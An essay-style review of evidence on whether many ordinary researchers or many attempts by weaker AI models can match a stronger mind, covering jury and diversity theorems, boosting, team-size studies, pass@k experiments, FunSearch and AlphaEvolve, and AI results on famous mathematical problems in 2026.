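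The protein races are the best evidence that more typical researchers can replace one another. About 25% of the projects in races came from the world's top 50 universities, compared with 24% of other projects. Among the racers, 28% of winners came from those universities, compared with 22% of losers, but winners and losers produced structures of almost equal quality. Everyone in these races knew which protein's structure they wanted to solve, and nearly all used the same technique. Backpropagation also needed only familiar calculus, and Linnainmaa, Werbos and LeCun were all students when they worked on it, though LeCun later shared computing's highest award.

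Multiple discovery therefore shows that highly able researchers can often replace one another, and that many competent teams can do so on a well-defined problem, but not that many ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one on a deep problem. A larger field depends less on any single genius if its growth brings in more people of the calibre of Poincaré or Hilbert. If it brings in only ordinary researchers, the record of multiple discoveries gives little reason to expect that, without Einstein, the larger field would have reached general relativity any sooner than a smaller one.

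## Can many weaker minds together do what one stronger mind does?

A group of researchers might have done what Einstein did even if none of them could have done it alone. Several mathematical results show that a group can perform much better than any of its members, and people often cite them as reasons to value group size over ability. But these results hold only under conditions that deep research problems often don't meet.

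### Voting

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the oldest of these results, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member votes independently with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 10,001 is right about 98% of the time. This happens because the share of correct votes settles close to 51% as the group grows, so it becomes less likely to fall below half.

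If p is below one half, the same reasoning implies that a large group is almost certain to be wrong. This is a danger with deep ideas, because most experts may at first find them implausible.

Weaker members can also make a good group worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that enlarging a group does not always improve it if the new members are less competent than the existing ones. For example, if an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. About 40 of the weaker voters, without the expert, would be as reliable as the expert alone.

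A more basic limit is that a vote only chooses among answers that somebody has already proposed. If ten thousand mathematicians vote on whether a conjecture is true, the vote doesn't produce a proof.

### Boosting

Boosting, a machine learning technique, does produce something new from weak parts. A learner is an algorithm that takes labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and produces a rule for classifying new ones. A weak learner's rules are only slightly better than guessing. Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that a weak learner's rules can always be combined into one that is as accurate as anyone wants.

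His method runs the weak learner three times. The first run uses ordinary examples. The second uses a mixture in which the first rule is wrong half the time, so the learner has to find something the first rule missed. The third uses only examples on which the first two rules disagree. The three rules then vote. If each has an error rate of a on its own examples, the combined rule has an error rate of at most

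3a² − 2a³

Combined rules can then replace the original ones, and the process repeats. Over six rounds, an error rate of 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 3% and 0.2%. This takes up to 729 runs of the weak learner.

The same formula gives the error rate of a majority of three independent voters. Schapire's method therefore gives a single learner, which might otherwise keep repeating its mistakes, the benefit of independent votes. Running the learner many times and taking a vote doesn't reliably do this, as the computer scientist Michael Kearns had already argued.

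The method works only if the learner beats guessing on every possible mixture of examples, including one with only the hardest. In research, this would require ordinary researchers to make some headway on exactly the problems that defeated their colleagues, and whether they can is the point in dispute. Without this condition, the result can fail. Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that if all examples are equally likely, there is a class of rules that an algorithm can learn to predict slightly better than guessing but can't learn to predict accurately.

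Boosting also needs many examples with known answers. An open problem has no known answer, although researchers can practise on solved ones.

### Diversity against ability

The most cited result in favour of varied groups comes from the economists Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random height between 0 and 100. Each solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the points 1, 4 and 11 places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of them is higher. In a group, the next solver continues from there, and the group stops when no member can find a higher point.

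A group of ten solvers picked at random scored 94.5 on average, compared with 92.6 for a group of the ten that did best on their own. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability", because the best solvers were too similar to help one another.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group beat the group of best solvers on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. They list the best solvers on several landscapes. On one, the nine best have only five different step lengths between them, while nine random solvers would have about 11 of the possible 12. A group gets stuck only where none of its step lengths leads higher, so the random group gets stuck less often.

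But a single solver with all 12 step lengths would do about as well as the random group, or better. Hong and Page gave every solver exactly three. In one of their runs, the best individual scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The simulation therefore shows that variety can outweigh a small advantage in ability, but it provides little evidence about how groups would do against a much stronger mind.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that one solver is better on average than all the others, and that for every answer short of the best, some solver in the population can improve on it. Under these conditions, a large enough random group beats an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger sample.

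The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two answers can be equally good, because a solver may then move from one to the other without improving. The corrected version still depends on unlimited copies of each solver. In her example with six solvers, fifty random picks will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best answer. The best 50 of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, and they do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers together with just one of them, so it is unsurprising that the full group does better.

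Defenders replied that the problem with ties is easy to fix and that Thompson's other points don't undermine the way political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues also rejected her claim that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness instead of diversity. Thompson had found that groups with the highest possible diversity scores did worse than typical random groups. But the score she took from Hong and Page compares step lengths position by position, so it can be high even if all the solvers have the same three lengths in different orders. When Grim and colleagues chose groups to cover as many step lengths as possible, those groups beat the random ones.

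Grim and colleagues object that the best solvers in the simulation are mostly lucky. Because the heights are random, a solver's success on one landscape doesn't predict its success on the next. They therefore made the landscapes smoother, so that nearby points had similar heights. Some solvers then did well on one landscape after another, as real experts do, and groups of the best solvers slightly outperformed random groups. Random groups did better again when there were many more step lengths to choose from.

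Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, goes further and proves a similar theorem, without copies, in which the more able group outperforms the more diverse one. Since reasonable-looking assumptions can give either result, neither theorem settles what happens in research. Hong and Page's theorem depends on the assumption that somebody can always improve on the current answer. If that were true of ordinary researchers, enough of them would eventually reach any idea, but advocates of headcount need to show that it is true, and the theorem only assumes it.

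Singer and Garzino Demo rely partly on this theorem when they predict that breakthroughs will come from varied teams of AI agents. Singer was one of Grim's coauthors, so he knows the theorem's limits well. Their prediction has other support, including the tendency of different researchers to miss different things.

### Blind spots that everyone shares

If everyone in a group misses the same problems, adding people stops helping. Suppose that 30% of the problems in a field are beyond everyone in a group, while each attempt at any of the others has a 10% chance of success. Averaged over all problems, an attempt succeeds 7% of the time. The table compares this group with one whose attempts each have an independent 7% chance on every problem:

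| Attempts per problem | Solved if attempts are independent | Solved if everyone misses the same 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 50 | 97% | 70% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 70% |

The groups have similar results after ten attempts, so a small trial could easily fail to reveal the limit. A stronger researcher who cannot solve 10% of problems, but solves 80% of the rest at the first attempt, would solve 72% of all problems on that attempt. That is more than the second group could solve in any number of attempts.

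Voting has a similar limit, because voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence, and if it is misleading, most of them will be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for this, in which large crowds are better than small groups but still fallible. If the shared evidence points the wrong way on 20% of questions and the right way on the rest, even an infinite crowd is right only 80% of the time.

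Including different kinds of researchers can raise the limit on what a group can solve. If three kinds each miss 30% of problems, independently of one another, all three will miss the same problem only 2.7% of the time. A few people of each kind will then solve problems that a million people of one kind never would.

For decades, doctors disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. Singer and Garzino Demo recount that a 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and nearly everyone stopped looking for them. A few dissenters still supported the idea, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were to blame, which more researchers studying acid would not have found.

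It is less clear how far variety helps with the deepest ideas. Different kinds of researcher may miss an idea for different reasons, in which case a mixed group has a good chance of finding it. But if the idea needs a concept that none of them can grasp, they will all miss it.

### Steps that must come in order

Some work doesn't divide up well, because each step depends on the one before. By Amdahl's law, a result from computer science, adding workers can never make a job more than 1/s times as fast, where s is the fraction of the job that has to be done in sequence. If that fraction is 20%, the job can go at most five times as fast.

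How many ordinary researchers it takes to match an abler one depends on whether each step can be checked separately. Suppose a new algorithm requires ten insights, each building on the last. On each attempt at a step, an ordinary researcher has a one-in-ten chance of getting it right, and an abler one has a one-in-two chance. If everyone can tell at once when a step is right, they can keep trying until somebody succeeds, then move on to the next. Ordinary researchers then need 100 attempts on average and the abler one needs 20, so the abler one does the work of five ordinary researchers.

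But if nobody can tell whether any step is right until all ten are in place, a single attempt has to get all ten right. On average, that takes ordinary researchers 10 billion attempts and the abler researcher 1,024, so the abler one is now equivalent to about 10 million ordinary ones. This is close to Bostrom's suggestion that some problems have too many interlocking parts for any loose collective to solve.

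Having more researchers can make up for low ability more easily when they find ways to test partial results. Mathematicians do this when they split a proof into lemmas, smaller results that they can prove separately. But finding the right lemmas for a hard problem may take great ability.

Even if every step is easy to check, adding people eventually stops saving time. With a thousand ordinary researchers working on each step, somebody will almost certainly succeed on the first try. If a try takes a month, the ten successive steps still take ten months, however many more people join.

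### Recognising the right answer

In Hong and Page's simulation, every solver can tell which of two answers is better, but real groups often fail to recognise a good answer even when one of their members has it.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 group discussions of a well-known logic puzzle. In the usual version, people see four cards and say which ones they must turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". Participants answered alone, then discussed the puzzle by text chat in groups of about three.

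Discussion raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.71 out of 1. But the group's final average was higher than its best member's initial score in only 18.4% of cases and lower in 47.8%. This is a demanding test, because a group with one member who starts with a perfect answer can match that score only if everyone else ends up with a perfect answer too. Still, the correct answer takes only a minute or two to explain. If people often fail to adopt it, they may well also fail to adopt an unfamiliar idea that takes months to understand.

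Tak and colleagues also tested groups of three AI agents on similar puzzles. When only one agent began with the right answer, the group ended up below that agent's initial score about half the time. Compared with people, the agents followed the majority more often, settled on an answer sooner and were less likely to share information that only one of them had. Changing how they held the discussion helped only modestly. The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

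A more varied group produces more varied suggestions, and somebody has to choose between them, which limits the benefits of diversity. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026), a paper on how firms learn from one another, distinguishes diversity among the people searching, which can substitute for ability, from diversity among the options, which makes the ability to evaluate them more valuable. A large, varied group of ordinary researchers may therefore need a few excellent judges, except where a reliable verifier such as Lean can evaluate the suggestions.

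### What a larger population provides

Larger populations also contain more exceptional people. If an ability follows a bell curve, we can work out roughly how far the best person is likely to stand above the average:

| Population | Best person, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3.1 |
| 1 million | about 4.8 |
| 8 billion | about 6.3 |
| 8 quadrillion, a million times today's population | about 8.2 |
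| 10²³ | about 10 |

Going from a million people to 8 billion raises the ability of the best person by only 1.5 standard deviations. To expect even one person 10 standard deviations above the mean, we would need about 10²³ people, more than 10 trillion times the Earth's population. Each extra standard deviation requires a larger multiple of the population than the last, because the bell curve falls by a larger factor with each step away from the mean.

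If ability follows a bell curve, the best minds in a much larger population would be only slightly better. If somebody built a mind 10 standard deviations above the human average, no realistic number of people would include its equal. People might still find the same ideas, since they could make many more attempts and build on each other's work.

The calculation assumes that the bell curve still holds far from the average, where nobody has enough data to check. Height doesn't follow the curve that far out. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 2.72 metres tall, or about 13 standard deviations above the average for American men. On a bell curve, nobody that tall should ever have lived. Wadlow had an overactive pituitary gland, and a single rare cause like this can have a much larger effect than the many small influences that produce a bell curve. Nobody knows whether anything similar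 happens with research ability. If it does, a large population could contain a few people far abler than the table suggests.

A society also has to find its exceptional people and give them the chance to do research. Many of the Olympiad contestants from poorer countries never got that chance.

### Research teams

Researchers often work in teams, so it matters how members of different ability combine. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones compared the impact of teams' papers and patents with that of the members' other work. They found that a team's impact is usually closer to what we would expect from its weaker members than from its stronger ones.

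Suppose one author's papers typically receive 10 citations and another's receive 40. The ordinary average is 25, but the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 16. If their joint papers followed the harmonic mean, they would receive 60% fewer citations than the stronger author's usual papers. This suggests that a weaker colleague can hold a stronger one back, although citations don't measure the depth of an idea. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that people tend to team up with others of similar impact, so very unequal teams are fairly rare and may be unusual in other ways.

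In a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found that small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large ones tended to develop existing ideas. Much of the difference remained when they compared large and small teams that included the same person, so original people preferring small teams can't fully explain it. But the work a team has chosen may affect its size, since one person may be able to propose a particle but building a detector takes hundreds.

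Size and quality are related differently in university research groups, whose members work in the same subject but not necessarily on the same papers. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used the ratings expert panels gave British research groups in 2008. The ratings support the view, described earlier, that quality per person rises with group size only until people have as many colleagues as they can keep up with.

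Kenna and Berche explain the initial rise in quality with group size by the number of pairs who can talk to each other. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a group of 5 has 10 and a group of 10 has 45. They acknowledge that good groups may also be large because they attract more staff and money, but argue that this isn't the main cause. If it were, the best groups would keep growing and the rise in quality wouldn't slow as it does.

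The group size at which the rise slows varies a lot between subjects. In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) put it at about 25 people in physics and 13 in applied mathematics. They found no such point in pure mathematics, even though some groups had as few as four members, and concluded that it must be four or lower. For computer science they found three possible values, 11, 33 and 49, perhaps because the subject combines theoretical work with large practical projects. Research on deep algorithms is probably more like pure mathematics, so it may gain little from large groups. Berche and colleagues stress that these are averages, and that some brilliant researchers still work alone on a profound problem for years, especially in pure mathematics.

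### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team, called the World, voted on each of its moves and usually had a day to do so. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but he said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

In Kasparov's game against the World, most of the voters could not have lasted long against him on their own, so the crowd was much stronger than its typical member. But the voters had help from four young experts, who recommended moves, and from strong players, including grandmasters, who shared analysis on a public message board. The American Irina Krush, then 15, was especially influential. She suggested a new move early in the game that led to a complicated position, and she organised much of the later analysis. Near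 the end, one of her recommendations arrived too late for the vote. The World chose a different move and resigned soon afterwards.

The crowd that played Kasparov did well partly because its weaker players could recognise good advice and vote for it. Chess suits a crowd better than most research does, because people can examine different lines of play at the same time and check them with computers. Kasparov had an advantage too, because he read the World's message board during the game, as he later admitted.

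## Can many tries by a weaker AI model match a stronger one?

Researchers can easily give an AI model the same problem 10,000 times, starting each run with no memory of the others. This lets them estimate the model's chance of solving each problem and compare it with a stronger model's. They can't do the same with a mathematician, because people remember earlier attempts, talk to each other and give up.

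The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which a model gets at least one of k attempts right. Suppose a test has two problems. On each attempt, model A has a 50% chance of solving the first problem and a 1% chance of solving the second. Model B has a 90% chance of solving the first but never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, A scores 25.5% on average and B scores 45%. With 100 attempts, A scores about 82%, while B can't score above 50%. Which model does better therefore depends on the number of attempts.

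Extra attempts help only if a verifier, such as Lean or a set of tests for a computer program, can pick out the right answer.

### Ten thousand attempts at each problem

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at maths problems, Lean proofs and programming contests. They also gave one model up to 250 attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The models were far weaker than today's, but the experiment is still one of the clearest on this question.

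DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which combined the stronger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% with one attempt. Repeated attempts by the weaker model could also be cheaper. Five attempts by DeepSeek fixed 29.6% of the faults for about $11 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the same tools fixed 26.7% for $51.

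These gains are large, but much smaller than the single-attempt success rates might suggest. The fourth column below shows what repetition would achieve if a model had the same chance on every problem:

| Model and task | Solved with one attempt | Attempts | Expected if all problems were equally hard | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, software faults | 15.9% | 5 | 58% | 29.6% |
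| DeepSeek, software faults | 15.9% | 250 | almost 100% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 86% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M, competition maths | 0.27% | 10,000 | almost 100% | 57% |

Most of a model's successes come from the problems that are easiest for it. Once it has solved those, its attempts at the remaining problems are far less likely to succeed. Its average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts it would need on a problem it usually fails.

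Some of Pythia's 57% may be luck, because Brown and colleagues checked only the final answer in maths, and bad reasoning can produce the right number. They found sound reasoning in over 90% of the 105 correct solutions they read, but those came from a stronger model on easier problems, so they don't show how often Pythia's reasoning was sound. A program that passes a contest's tests is much harder to guess than a number. None of the eight Pythia models solved any contest problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training.

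Without a verifier, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. On competition maths, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by taking the most common one or by using another model to score them. Over the same increase in attempts, the method that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems solved. Voting fails here because a right answer that appears once in a hundred attempts loses to any mistake that appears more often.

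### Does training add abilities or only speed up the search?

A *base model* has learned only to predict text. AI companies often train it further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts each problem several times, a verifier checks the answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. In 2025 researchers began to debate whether this gives the model new abilities or only helps it find answers in fewer attempts that it could already find. If the second view is right, the base model would match the trained one given enough attempts.

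Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained versions on maths, coding and visual problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition maths problems that it hadn't trained on:

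| Amount of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. Some of these answers could also be lucky guesses, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per question, and that many random guesses would hit the right answer at least once on about 64% of questions. They therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six questions they could judge. Coding problems, where guessing hardly helps, showed the same pattern.

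Yue and colleagues conclude that a model trained with reinforcement learning stays within the limits of its base model. They found that *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did widen the range of problems it could solve. This fits the view that some solutions must first come from a stronger mind, even if a weaker one can then learn to produce them.

Several replies describe training that seems to let a model solve problems its base model could not. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a model for much longer and reported success on problems that the base model had never solved. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial programming problems on which the base model failed every attempt. Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because it produced none. When training first rewarded partial progress and only later required full correctness,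 the model explored for a long time and then suddenly learned to solve the problems.

Another experiment is less convincing as evidence of new abilities. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding each correct step raised the frequency of a behaviour from about 0.5% of attempts to nearly 50%, when rewarding only the final result had failed. But a base model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. Making a rare behaviour common is very useful, but the base model could already produce this one.

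*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the falling pass@256 scores. Standard training gives the model about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can't raise pass@256. But the extra training can make the model's answers more alike, which lowers its chances on other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

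So the total can fall despite some gains. Chen and colleagues found that early in training, the model became able to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, although it lost a larger number of others. That alone doesn't prove the abilities were new, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Another 256 attempts by the base model would probably have solved some of these problems too. Their stronger evidence is that pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's score when they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed.

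Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 50 steps about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now fairly easily solve a problem that was out of reach in practice.

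Learning a new kind of step seems harder. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that had practised basic skills improved little on harder tasks that also required a skill they hadn't practised, such as dividing points in space along a chosen dimension. Yue's and Chen's groups both used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the much larger models that leading companies train for longer.

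### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In these experiments every attempt starts from scratch, but systems that search for new algorithms let later attempts build on earlier ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. It prompts a language model to write a short program, scores the program automatically, and includes some of the best programs so far in the prompt for the next one.

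FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any found before. The search used about a million programs, and the team chose a fast model over a better but slower one. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, only 4 of 140 runs found the record set, so someone repeating the search would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding it.

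The supplement also compares FunSearch's usual model, Codey, with the weaker StarCoder. The task was to build a full *admissible set*, which is used to combine small cap sets into large ones. Codey succeeded in two of five runs of about 2.5 million programs each, and StarCoder in none. Five runs are too few to show a real difference, since a model with a 40% chance of success per run would fail all five about 8% of the time. StarCoder's incomplete sets were still good enough to beat the previous record.

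The team also replaced the language model with random changes to the code. Even after more than 50 million programs, twenty times as many as with the language model, every run had stopped improving at least 240 members short of the full set of 3,003.

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, uses stronger models and needs thousands of programs instead of millions (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

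Stronger models are only one of the differences between AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, so the comparison doesn't show that one program from the stronger models is as useful as a thousand from the weaker one. AlphaEvolve also gives its models much more information, lets them rewrite whole files instead of one function, and can spend hours testing a single program. Often the program it writes is itself a search method that tries millions of candidates, so a count of programs understates how much searching takes place.

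Novikov and colleagues ran a fairer test by replacing AlphaEvolve's mixture of small and large models with a single small one and keeping the rest of the system the same. The results on matrix multiplication were significantly worse for the same computing budget. Results also got worse when they removed the evolutionary process, so that the models always started from the same initial program.

### How many weak attempts is a strong one worth?

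Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give the most direct estimate of how many more tries a weaker model needs to match a stronger one. They ran AlphaEvolve with an expensive model and with one that cost 15 to 30 times less for the same amount of text. On a fairly simple problem about inequalities, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result. If the calls were of similar length, it cost between a fifteenth and a seventh as much.

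Georgiev and colleagues report that the cheap model tends to need more calls, relative to the stronger model, on harder problems, and that it never found the most elaborate constructions of *Nikodym sets*. For every point of a finite space, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through that point, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible.

Brown and colleagues compared two Llama-3 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. An attempt by the larger model takes roughly nine times as much computing power. For the same total computing power, the smaller model solved more maths problems and found more Lean proofs, so on those tasks one attempt by the larger model was worth fewer than about nine by the smaller one. On programming contests, the larger model nearly always did better for the same computing power, so one of its attempts was usually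 worth more than about nine.

| Task | Weaker and stronger source of attempts | Weaker attempts worth one stronger attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Software faults | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | fewer than 5 |
| Maths problems and Lean proofs | Llama-3 8B and 70B | fewer than about 9 |
| Programming contests | Llama-3 8B and 70B | usually more than about 9 |
| Simple inequality problem | cheap and expensive models in AlphaEvolve | about 2 |
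| Elaborate Nikodym sets | cheap and expensive models in AlphaEvolve | no number tried was enough |
| Full admissible set | random changes and Codey | no number tried was enough |

Within one family of models and one kind of task, the number of attempts a smaller model needs can be a fairly constant multiple of the number a larger one needs. Brown and colleagues found that if a smaller model needs ten times as many attempts as a larger one to solve 20% of a test, it needs roughly ten times as many to solve 40%, even though the added problems are harder. The multiple varies most between kinds of task, and no number of attempts is enough when the weaker model lacks something essential, as Pythia apparently did with code.

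The rate should also get worse on problems that take a long chain of steps nobody can check separately, like the earlier algorithm that needs ten insights. If one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 80%, the weaker model needs on average about 3 times as many attempts to solve a 10-step problem, 360 times as many for a 50-step problem and 130,000 times as many for a 100-step problem.

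Some results from 2026 look much better for weaker models. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a search system that sends about 90% of its requests to a small model. The system beat the best published results of rivals that used GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro on six of seven computer-systems problems. It spent $4.50 on most problems, while its rivals spent $15 to $30. It keeps a varied collection of programs, so a small model that repeats itself does little harm to the search.

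But LEVI also uses a larger model. The small model makes local improvements, and at intervals the larger one looks at several different kinds of solution and proposes a new kind. Tanveer warns that without the larger model the search might only refine the approaches it began with. An example in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* divides the work in the same proportion, with a weight of 0.9 for a cheaper model and 0.1 for a stronger one. Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap models made the suggestions more varied.

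On some tasks, the choice of model hardly matters. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on problems such as choosing which nodes to remove from a network to limit the spread of an infection. With every budget tested, all three beat the best conventional method and reached similar scores. They may have been close to the best possible score, which would have left a stronger model little room to do better.

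Estimates of this kind can also change with the number of runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) compared three search strategies while varying the number and length of independent runs. On one task, the strategy that ranked last with one run ranked first with forty. Many published comparisons use one to three runs, so a small difference between two models could easily reverse with more.

### Are these tasks too easy?

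These results may not apply to deep discoveries. Contest problems have known solutions that a good student can write down in a few hours, and models' training data includes many similar problems. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve worked on open problems, but some of the improvements were tiny. For example, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound for one problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Georgiev and colleagues say that human experts using more traditional methods could probably have matched some of their results.

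How attempts are scored matters even more than the size of the improvements. AlphaEvolve works best when a slightly better program gets a slightly better score, and it sometimes struggles otherwise. Such a score lets many weak attempts add up, just as checking every step does in a long proof. But a new concept may not improve the score until the whole theory around it is in place. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that stronger models would have a bigger advantage on problems that need deeper mathematical insight.

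In the work on cap sets, a single human insight helped FunSearch solve a problem it had failed to solve, but people reached that insight only by reading a program FunSearch had already written. FunSearch failed to build the full admissible set of 3,003 members when it searched without restrictions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then noticed that a program it had written for a smaller set treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, FunSearch found the full set in two of the five runs with Codey.

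## Did AI solve famous mathematical problems through better ideas or more search?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve worked on problems where a program could score every attempt. Between May and November 2026, AI models solved famous problems that had no such score and that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If the models succeeded by trying far more approaches than people had, enough ordinary researchers might have solved them too. If the models needed few attempts because each was unusually good, the results are evidence that smarter researchers can reach ideas that many ordinary ones cannot.

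### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. The disproof shows that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs.

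In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, reported that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

OpenAI published results on ten more problems on 1 August. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations can't approximate. Another was about colouring the lines between points. If each line gets one of k colours, a large enough set of points must contain a triangle of a single colour, and the model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially in k. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* also lists a better limit on how densely spheres can fill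 high-dimensional space, improving on one from 1978.

In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes it. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

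In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x. One of the October papers had proved a weaker version, the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which limits the difference to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, that limit is about 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

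The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

### How much searching did the models do?

OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the computing power cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). This suggests that using many agents helped, but it doesn't show that so many were needed, since a smaller team might also have solved the problem.

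The October results suggest that little search was needed. OpenAI said that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that each result used 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and cost $100 to $1,000.

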